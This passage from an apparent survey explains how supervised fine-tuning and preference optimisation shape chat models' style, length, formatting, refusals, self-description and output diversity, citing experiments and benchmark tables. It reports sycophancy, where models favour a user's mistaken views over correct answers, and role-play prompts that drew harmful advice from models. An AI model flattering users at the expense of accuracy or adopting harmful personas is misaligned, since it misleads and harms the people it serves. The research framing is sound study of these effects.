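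*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the OLMo 2 Instruct models as competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The models follow the practices of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. GPT-3.5 Turbo is from the same generation as the ChatGPT that the 2023 student models failed to match.

Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the larger Olmo 3.1 Instruct model after SFT and at the end of training. Qwen 3 32B is a useful comparison because it generated many of the preferred answers in Olmo's preference data.

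| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B after SFT | Olmo 3.1 32B finished | Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 80.9 | 85.8 |
| Less common facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 93.4 | 84.3 |
| Chat answers (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 89.5 | 81.6 |

After SFT alone, the open model follows precise instructions as well as Qwen and comes close on less common facts. It is further behind on general knowledge and mathematics, and furthest behind on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers. The AlpacaEval gap is surprising if SFT is mainly good at copying style. The training stages after SFT put the finished model ahead of Qwen on mathematics.

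Models also gained ability from imitation on this scale. When Ettinger and colleagues skipped the SFT on reasoning that normally comes first, a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's average score fell from 47.8 to 44.5, and its mathematics score fell from 65.9 to 60.3. Its AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 27.1 to 27.0. With the reasoning stage included, the Instruct model still gave short answers with no trace of the long reasoning it had imitated, so the second round of SFT had replaced the style of the first while keeping much of the ability.

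Progress since then has been smaller. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* lists an average score of 73.2 for its reasoning model across several kinds of test, including chat, against 72.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. It also acknowledges that proprietary models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 still lead much of the field's progress. Open models trained to copy assistants have overtaken the chatbots of 2023, but newer assistants are now better ones to copy.

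### What one open mixture contains

Olmo 3's Instruct data shows what a student now copies. The table groups its 2.15 million SFT prompts by subject.

| Material | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Code | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Everyday chat | 309,538 | 14.4% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Instructions with precise constraints | 136,833 | 6.4% |
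| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Older language tasks and other material | 95,050 | 4.4% |

The responses came from several teachers and differ in style. The everyday chat, mostly WildChat prompts with updated answers from GPT-4.1, is most likely to have a chat product's headings, lists and courtesy. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the science answers, and the developers kept its conclusions but removed its reasoning. The older language tasks mostly have short, plain answers.

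In about 200,000 of the tool-use examples, OpenAI models wrote the whole exchange, including the user's messages and the tools' output. In some of these examples, the assistant turns down a request that its tools can't handle. Here the developer specified the tone directly, by instructing the models to give a concise, accurate and polite explanation.

Chat is a minority of the mixture, but it has a large effect on how judges rate a model's answers. In trials on OLMo 2, Ettinger and colleagues started from 100,000 mixed examples and added one type of data at a time. Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the seven other additions, which included code, mathematics and safety, raised it above 6.8. WildChat raised the mathematics score only from 6.6 to 6.9. GPT-4.1 is also the AlpacaEval judge in Olmo 3's evaluations, so a model trained on GPT-4.1's answers may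 have an advantage there.

Other open developers use different teacher models. *K2-Horizon* reports that its SFT data came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that wrote both the tasks and the worked examples. Models trained on their output could pick up different habits from those Olmo picks up from GPT-4.1, even if all of them sound like assistants.

### Finding the teacher in the student's text

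Classifiers can easily tell chatbots apart by their writing, so researchers can check whether a student model writes like its teacher. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was 88.9% when the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, 73.1% when they replaced the words with a placeholder and kept only the Markdown formatting, and 91.8% when another model translated the responses into Chinese. The chatbots therefore differ recognisably in vocabulary, layout and content.

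Formatting makes it much easier to tell post-trained models apart than base models. Using only Markdown formatting, a classifier identified which of four instruction-tuned models wrote a text 77.7% of the time, compared with 38.5% for their base versions (chance is 25%). The task could explain part of this difference, because the base models continued web pages while the instruction-tuned models answered chat prompts.

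Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, one on responses from the instruction-tuned version of Llama and the other on responses from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

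Together, these tests are strong evidence that a model's recognisable style depends far more on its SFT responses than on its base model. Some trace of the base model remains, since 59.8% is better than chance. The experiments cover only a few models of similar size, though, and two models trained on ChatGPT's responses can resemble each other without closely resembling ChatGPT. Measuring their resemblance to ChatGPT would require training a classifier to separate their answers from ChatGPT's.

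The same method is less reliable for guessing where an unfamiliar model's style came from. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok, it assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. xAI might have trained Grok on ChatGPT's text, but the classifier had to choose one of five other models, and ChatGPT may just have been the closest match.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student model's output can be used to identify the teacher model whose responses it was trained on. The student was GPT-2, trained on responses from one of five teachers for tasks such as summarising news, answering questions and following instructions. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each teacher's gave almost no useful signal, and neither did checking which teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability.

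Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four. For example, "a wide range of" is an article, an adjective, a noun and a preposition. A simple classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. (These figures come from the paper's table; some figures in its text are several points lower.) On general instruction-following, the task closest to chat, word sequences worked slightly better than grammar. A student seems to inherit sentence patterns as well as phrases, but the signal was far from clear in a model as small as GPT-2.

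Newer methods are more accurate. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes one that identified the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven publicly released student models tested. All seven had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so this test alone doesn't show how well the method identifies other teachers.

### Length and layout

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) show in *PersonaFactory* which visible features a student model takes from its teacher models. They started with 100,000 conversations in which a model had rewritten the users' messages to sound like many different people. The teachers then answered in their default style, after reading a description of the user, or after reading both the description and instructions for a response style suited to that user. The students saw the conversations without the descriptions or style instructions.

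Doan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on each version. They tested the resulting models on 300 new requests, each written in the voices of 12 users. The table also includes Meta's instruction-tuned Llama.

| Model | Teachers' answers | Median words | With headings | With bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Default style | 497 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written for the user | 195 | 12.9% | 43.0% |
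| Llama 3.1 8B | Written for the user, in a chosen style | 210 | 8.2% | 45.6% |
| Apertus 8B | Default style | 666 | 75.1% | 70.9% |
| Apertus 8B | Written for the user | 293 | 10.2% | 47.5% |
| Apertus 8B | Written for the user, in a chosen style | 299 | 7.4% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta's own post-training | 426 | 6.5% | 67.9% |

The user's messages were the same in all three versions, so the answers must have caused the differences between them. Students trained on the default answers used headings about six to ten times as often as the others. Meta's version of the same Llama rarely used headings, so the habit did not come from the base model alone. The length of the students' answers also followed that of their teachers' answers. In a separate sample of 1,000 conversations, the teachers' median answer was 521 words by default, 266 after they had read about the user, and 271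 with the added style.

The students trained on default answers also varied their style least from user to user, but they still wrote more formally to formal users, so they had learned how their teachers adapt to a user as well as what a typical answer looks like. Doan and colleagues trained each model only once on each version, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the differences in headings and length are too large to be.

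Another of their experiments separates style from ability. They replaced the assistant's answers in about 80,000 conversations with answers from their own teachers, leaving the users' messages unchanged. This lengthened the median answer from 1,131 to 2,618 characters. They trained Apertus three times on each version, and no average benchmark score changed by more than three points. Changing the teacher can therefore more than double the length of the answers a student learns from without making the student much better or worse at the tasks these benchmarks test.

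### Tone

Tone seems to need the fewest examples. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on conversational answers suitable for reading aloud, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had written. With suitable settings, 100 examples were enough to make over 90% of the model's answers count as conversational. Prompting the original model to write that way was much less effective.

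The measure was a readability formula, which favors short words and sentences, so it can't capture warmth or courtesy. The student model had already been through post-training, so the result shows that a tuned model can quickly switch tones, which is easier than teaching a base model to be an assistant.

### Self-description and the wrong developer

Students also copy how a teacher describes itself. Šekrst's counts and checkpoints showed that a small OLMo 2 model began to describe itself as an AI during SFT. That description is also true of the student, but some others are true only of the teacher. If a training response says that OpenAI created the speaker, SFT trains the student to repeat it, and an open model can end up naming the wrong company as its developer.

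To prevent this, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out mentions of other developers and of knowledge cutoff dates, so that Olmo would not repeat another model's date as its own. They report that a model trained on so much of other models' text needs considerable work on its data and system prompt to keep its own identity. Before training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they filtered again to remove responses in which the speaker claimed to be another model and irrelevant requests such as generating a photo. The new mixture had 14,552 fewer prompts than the 7-billion-parameter model's, and nearly half of the reduction was in WildChat.

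They also had to remove habits unrelated to self-description. About one in a thousand of QwQ's responses was heavily repetitive, including some with correct final answers. Others switched into Chinese or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning.

Google DeepMind's experiment with dates showed that such filtering has limits. A search for company names might likewise miss responses that suggest a different developer without naming it.

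### Refusals

Students can also learn to refuse from a teacher. Gudibande and colleagues prompted their models with text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations. With more imitation data, the students produced less toxic text because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The researchers had written no safety examples, so the students had picked up the effects of OpenAI's safety training from ordinary saved conversations.

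Current open mixtures deliberately include refusals. Olmo's has over 110,000 safety prompts, compared with 13 in LIMA. After SFT, the smaller Olmo Instruct model averaged 89.5 on safety tests, while Qwen 3 8B averaged 78.4. The later training stages did not improve Olmo's score, which ended at 87.6. SFT on enough suitable examples therefore appears to teach refusal almost completely. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal was the one habit they could clearly weaken by removing the relevant SFT examples.

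### Where more copying stopped helping

SFT on open data can reproduce most of a teacher's formatting, length, tone and refusals. It also copies the teacher's self-description so closely that developers have to correct it. It is less successful at making the student as factually reliable as the teacher. Olmo's AlpacaEval scores after SFT also suggest that its chat answers lack something that affects how they are judged, but they don't show what.

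More examples from a better teacher do not always help. Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of their reasoning model on responses from Qwen 3 32B, one of the few strong models whose reasoning is public. The model got worse, which they took as a sign that it was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. The same responses did help when used as the preferred answers in DPO pairs.

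## What preference optimisation adds after supervised fine-tuning

DPO could still improve Olmo's reasoning model with responses that no longer helped it in SFT. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and moves the model further in the direction of the difference between them. That difference often includes style, so if the better answers also have more headings, the model learns to use headings, whether or not anyone wanted them. In principle, SFT makes a habit about as frequent as it is in the examples, while preference optimisation can make it much more frequent.

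### How a mild preference becomes a habit

RLHF needs a mathematical description of how judges choose. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a reward *r*. The probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that judges prefer one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards, so two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If an answer with a list earns 0.4 more reward than one without, judges pick it about 60% of the time.

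RLHF then trains the language model π to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The best solution is the formula that showed how an uncommon lighthouse story could become a common one:

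$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

DPO is designed to reach the same solution. For lists, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of a list by *e* to the power 0.4/β. With β = 0.1, that factor is *e*⁴, or about 55. If the SFT model uses lists in 10% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 9 before training and about 55 to 9 after. The new model therefore uses lists in about 86% of its answers, although the judges only slightly preferred lists.

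The result depends on β and on how common lists were to begin with:

| β | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 14% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 86% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

SFT sets the starting rate of each habit, and a habit that starts at zero stays at zero, so two developers with the same judge and the same β could end up with very different models. In the row for β = 0.1, a model that starts with lists in 1% of its answers ends with them in about a third.

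Real training is more complicated than this calculation, since judges who like a list in a recipe may dislike one in a letter of condolence. But the calculation still shows that a habit can appear in nearly every answer without the judges strongly preferring it.

### Length, layout and flattery

Length was the first of these biases to attract much attention. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that much of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer responses. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the SFT model. This result may reflect the evaluation as much as the training, because a judge who favours long answers will also rate a long-winded model as improved.

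Developers and evaluators have since begun to correct for this bias toward longer answers. Capping the difference in length between the two answers in each of Olmo's chat pairs weakens the bias but doesn't remove it, because the preferred answer can still be the longer one in most pairs.

Judges favour certain layouts too. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reported that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all preferred lists, bold type, links and emoji. A reward model developed a strong bias towards such formatting even when biased pairs made up less than 1% of its training data. A similar preference in Claude could explain why the early talkie wrote listicles.

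Flattery affects the content of an answer as well as its tone. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined human preference data and found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

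Preference training isn't needed for ordinary courtesy, since LIMA learned it without any. The evidence about judges concerns agreement at the expense of accuracy, which goes further than courtesy.

### "Delve"

A preference for particular words is harder to detect, because most people don't notice it in themselves. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common. They identified 21, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that ChatGPT-3.5 also used much more than scientists did. The words were not unusually common in Wikipedia, news text or older abstracts, which makes pretraining an unlikely source. Juzek and Ward also found no support for a popular theory that the words came from the regional English of the workers who rated responses.

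They then measured how uncertain Llama 2 was about each word of 10,000 human abstracts and of ChatGPT's versions of them. The base model was almost equally uncertain about both, at 1.62 and 1.63. The chat version was less uncertain about ChatGPT's versions, at 0.89 compared with 1.05 for the human abstracts. Chat training had therefore made ChatGPT's prose more predictable to the model, but that training included both SFT and RLHF, and the test can't separate their effects.

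In the first direct test on people, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. They showed no significant preference overall, and they disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. The word may already have been notorious. Juzek and Ward also blamed their materials, because they had told ChatGPT to include the words, sometimes where they didn't fit.

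A better-designed experiment followed in Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B to find words that tuning had made more common. The tuned model then wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract, and they paired a version that had many of these words with one of similar length that had few. They left out versions with the best-known overused words, such as "delve". They recruited participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit their raters there. Participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

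Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6. But the tuned Llama used "underscore" 125 times per million words, 29 times the base model's rate of 4.3. Producing that increase would require a β below 0.03. The preference for any one word was probably smaller still, because each pair differed in many words. Inattentive raters might have hidden a stronger preference, since careless choices pull the result towards 50%. Even so, the measured preference looks too weak to explain the whole increase.

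The word "nuanced" was an exception. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", although that word showed the largest increase of any between the two models. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have noticed it, as they do "delve". They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

They treat human feedback as the most plausible cause partly because nobody had linked instruction tuning to overused words. That argument is now weaker, because Sun and colleagues' experiments showed that SFT transmits a teacher model's habits, and in Mahapatra's counts a base model used "delve into" more than any tuned model did. Raters may have encouraged these words in early chatbots, and later models may then have learned them from chatbot text in SFT data and on the web, but nobody has traced that whole route for any word.

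### A preference for the familiar

Judges may also favour whatever is conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and base it on psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They split the reward into the real usefulness of a response and a bonus for being typical, measured by its probability under a base model:

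$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. Substituting this reward into the best solution gives

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. In an invented example, a model produces four equally good jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If γ is 3, the shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The first joke gains share only because it sounds more like the jokes the judges already know, even if they find all four equally funny.

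To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct responses can still differ in other ways. A clumsy or confusing one can be both less probable and less helpful, so some of the estimated bias may be good judgement by the raters.

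The theory is better at explaining why a model's answers become alike than at explaining assistant style. The formula assumes that the reference model is the base model, but it is usually the SFT model. In that case, typicality bias pulls the SFT model's answers back towards text that has a high probability under the base model. That could strengthen a numbered list in a recipe, which human writers also use, but it should hardly favour "As an AI language model", a phrase human writers almost never use.

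Preference training doesn't seem to erase the less typical answers. Models asked directly to name a US state mostly answered California or Texas. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for several answers with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus. Asking this way also made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. However, when *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) showed models all the earlier stories before they wrote the next one, the new stories were still much more like each other than like human ones.

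### One model's fiction after each stage

The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements of style come from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of published stories to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The openings covered 40% to 90% of each story, and each version wrote five continuations per opening. The table shows the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

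| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in style between stories, relative to human | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing surprise, curiosity or conflict | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

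The second row shows how much the change in meaning from one sentence to the next varies in size within a story. Human writers stay on a subject for a while and then jump, whereas the later versions of Olmo change subject more evenly. Their stories are also calmer and more like one another. RLVR added little to the effects of SFT and DPO.

SFT appears to have by far the largest effect on style, mostly because the input changed at the same step. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other versions received a chat template and an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the instruction by giving it to the base model in plain text. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the variance in style from 3.02 to 0.70. SFT then reduced it to 0.52, and DPO to 0.34.

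The base model's text may also have been partly incoherent. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors, and the researchers used a sampling setting that makes unlikely words more common. Rambling text could raise the variance without being usefully varied.

Comparisons between SFT and DPO avoid both problems, because the two versions received the same instruction and wrote at similar length. Among the five continuations of a single opening, variance in style was 83% of the base model's level after SFT and 37% after DPO. On 100 stories from a free self-publishing site, SFT raised the variance between stories from 1.01 to 1.45 times the human level, and DPO then cut it to 0.31. DPO was the main cause of the narrowing in style there.

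Emotion followed a different pattern, with SFT reducing it more than DPO did. With the instruction, the share of sentences for *The New Yorker* that showed surprise, curiosity or conflict fell from 68.9% in the base model to 36.5% after SFT and 22.0% after DPO.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that training removes excess emotion and steadies the style as a good editor might, because the finished model's stories are closer to amateur writing than to the edited fiction of *The New Yorker*. They did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat, and their results cover only one line of models. The post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma also wrote less emotional stories than the base versions, but those comparisons can't show which training stage caused the difference.

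### Why studies disagree about the stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared different training routes from one base model. They asked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 for 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes in this variety as a percentage of the base model's.

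| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Both full routes ended with about a third of the original variety but lost it at different stages. Two teacher models wrote the reasoning data for Think, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT on such similar responses left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct data came from more sources, so more variety survived until DPO. This explanation is likely, but the two models also had different preference data. Only Instruct trained on pairs that GPT had judged, which may have reduced its variety more.

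Some of the lost variety was not useful. In one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, because the base model's variety had come largely from different mistakes. By the same measure, 83% of the loss remained on instructions with checkable constraints. Vocabulary, however, stayed as varied or became more so, which means the models often expressed the same content in different words.

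The effect is also not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for some combinations of model and dataset, outputs are more varied than the text the model should match. Studies that attribute uniform answers to SFT and studies that attribute them to DPO may both be right about the models they tested.

### Em dashes

The em dash is probably the best-known sign of AI writing, and models now differ greatly in how often they use it. In early 2026, *The Last Fingerprint* measured its frequency in essays by twelve deployed models from five companies. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a high rate is weak evidence that a machine wrote a text.

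The study also tested whether instructions could remove the dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for four models.

| What the prompt ruled out | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction to avoid Markdown removed headings, lists and bold type from all four models' essays. GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes even when told not to. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, hardly used them even without being told, so complaints about older versions of ChatGPT may not apply to newer ones.

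*The Last Fingerprint* explains these measurements by proposing that em dashes are Markdown "leaking into prose". Pretraining text from sites such as GitHub uses dashes to mark lists and divisions, so a model might learn to mark every boundary with a dash. Raters would then reward the habit because it looks organised. When a user forbids Markdown, the model still uses em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation.

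The measurements give only limited support to the theory that language models use em dashes because they were pretrained on Markdown. Across the twelve models, the rates of em dashes and Markdown features correlate at about 0.57, which would fit a shared cause. But that cause could be post-training that rewards both, and Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes with little Markdown. The one base model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, used four em dashes in 8,186 words, far below the human average. One would expect a higher rate if pretraining on Markdown had taught it to use them.

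The study acknowledges that the theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain heavy use of em dashes as amplification by post-training and their absence as suppression. More simply, models may have learned the dash from digitised nineteenth-century books, or raters may think it makes prose sound educated. The measurements do show that developers' choices after pretraining matter a great deal, since Meta's tuning removed even the few dashes its base model used. They don't show whether those choices concerned SFT examples or preferences.

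### Answers that are too long for the request

A chat model often adds a caveat or an offer of help after answering, even when the user wanted one sentence. Biased judges could cause this, but Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, produced it with SFT alone. Han trained three versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same 240 requests, which were variations on 12 basic cases, but used different responses for each version. Han then gave each version new requests that limited how much it should write. The table shows the average length of the answers in Chinese characters.

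| Responses used in training | Told not to ramble | Told to stay within the request | Told to add no extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the question | 23.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| Expanded, to avoid saying too little | 33.8 | 40.4 | 28.6 |
| The minimum needed | 28.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 |

The version trained on expanded responses wrote the longest answers under every instruction, though the difference in the last column could be due to chance. In another test, Han supplied a sufficient answer and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on expanded responses stopped immediately in 3 of 100 cases, compared with 49 for the version trained on proportionate ones. Han concludes that such models plan too much content and also fail to stop once the answer is sufficient.

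Han also gave the small models a second round of training. More SFT on expanded responses raised the proportionate version's average length from 22 to 97 characters when the model had to stay within the request, while training on preference pairs that favoured expansion raised it only to 47. Training on preference pairs that favoured brevity cut the expanded version's average from 40 characters to 13, so preference training could reverse what SFT had taught.

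These second-round results come from 12 prompts per instruction. When Han repeated the experiment in English with another small model, SmolLM2, the version trained on expanded responses again wrote the most, but the second round of expanded SFT made almost no difference. The expanded training responses were longer than the others, so the models may simply have learned to write more. The experiment shows that SFT can cause the problem, but its ranking of the two methods is much less certain.

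### Which stage accounts for which feature

The evidence that SFT produces the assistant style is strongest for framing, because the OLMo 2 model Šekrst studied learned to describe itself as an AI during SFT. DPO then changed some of what it claimed about itself. In Olmo 3, refusal also comes mainly from SFT.

Preference optimisation is a more likely source than supervised fine-tuning of flattery in the strong sense, and of much of the sameness of style in Olmo's fiction. It can create these habits even when no example would look flattering or repetitive to a developer, because a small, consistent difference between winning and losing answers is enough.

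Both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation contribute to layout and length. Doan and colleagues' student models learned to use headings from SFT responses alone, but biased judges can then multiply the rate at which a model uses them. For overused words and em dashes, the evidence points to post-training in general, and no published experiment has separated the effects of the two stages.

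Finding that a model learned a feature from SFT also doesn't explain how the feature got into the SFT examples. If Olmo learned to use lists from GPT-4.1's responses, those responses may contain lists because a rater at OpenAI preferred them years earlier.

Researchers could easily answer part of this question for Olmo, because all its checkpoints are public. They could send the same everyday questions to each one and count the lists, greetings, caveats and closing offers of help. If the counts rose at DPO, they could repeat that stage with preference pairs matched for length and layout, and see how much of the rise remained.

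## Comparing base and post-trained models from the inside

Counting lists and greetings at each checkpoint would show when a model's writing changed, but not whether training had built something new or brought out something already there. A post-trained model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from the same weights, so researchers can give both the same text and compare the numbers each computes while processing it.

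### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in several dozen layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Later layers take these activations as input, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activations.

We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond at least roughly to a direction in that space. To find a direction for politeness, for example, a researcher averages the activations over many polite texts and subtracts the average over many rude ones.

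Suppose each list had only two numbers (all invented here). If the polite average is (4, 5) and the rude average is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling it to a length of 1. We place a new text along this direction by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. A text at (1, 4) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8, about halfway between the rude average's 1.4 and the polite average's 6.4.

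Steering changes the activations while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and α sets how far to move. With α = 2, the text at (1, 4) moves to (2.2, 5.6) and its score rises to 5.8. If the model then writes more politely, the direction influences its output rather than merely correlating with politeness. Anand and colleagues also used a difference between averages to get the style direction they subtracted from post-trained models, but they compared two models rather than two kinds of text.

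### Where the assistant sits among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* used directions to compare the assistant with other characters a model can play. The researchers studied post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude to generate 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, every model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role from each model.

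GPT-4.1-mini checked whether the model had taken on the role. If at least ten answers passed, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in those answers to get a vector for the role. They also averaged the activations from answers each model gave as itself.

They then found the direction along which the role vectors differed most, the leading principal component. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was only 3% of the total range away from the professional end. On the next nine components, it was much closer to the middle.

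The choice of roles affects this result, since a list with many ghosts and oracles is likely to produce a component that separates them from office workers. But the researchers did not specify the assistant's position in the analysis, and the assistant was at one extreme in all three models. They repeated the analysis with 240 character traits. The assistant was closest to calm and methodical in Gemma, to patient and diplomatic in Llama, and to pensive and educational in Qwen. These traits would all fit the even, polite tone of a chat model.

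The Assistant Axis used for steering is the default assistant's average minus the average of all fully played roles. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another persona. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own name and developer, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

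Steering towards the assistant end had the opposite effect. The researchers used prompts that assign the model a harmful character, such as a hacker, and ask for that character's advice. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering reduced this rate substantially, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to harmless advice rather than refusing. Self-description, tone and harmlessness therefore change together along a single direction, as expected if they belong to one character.

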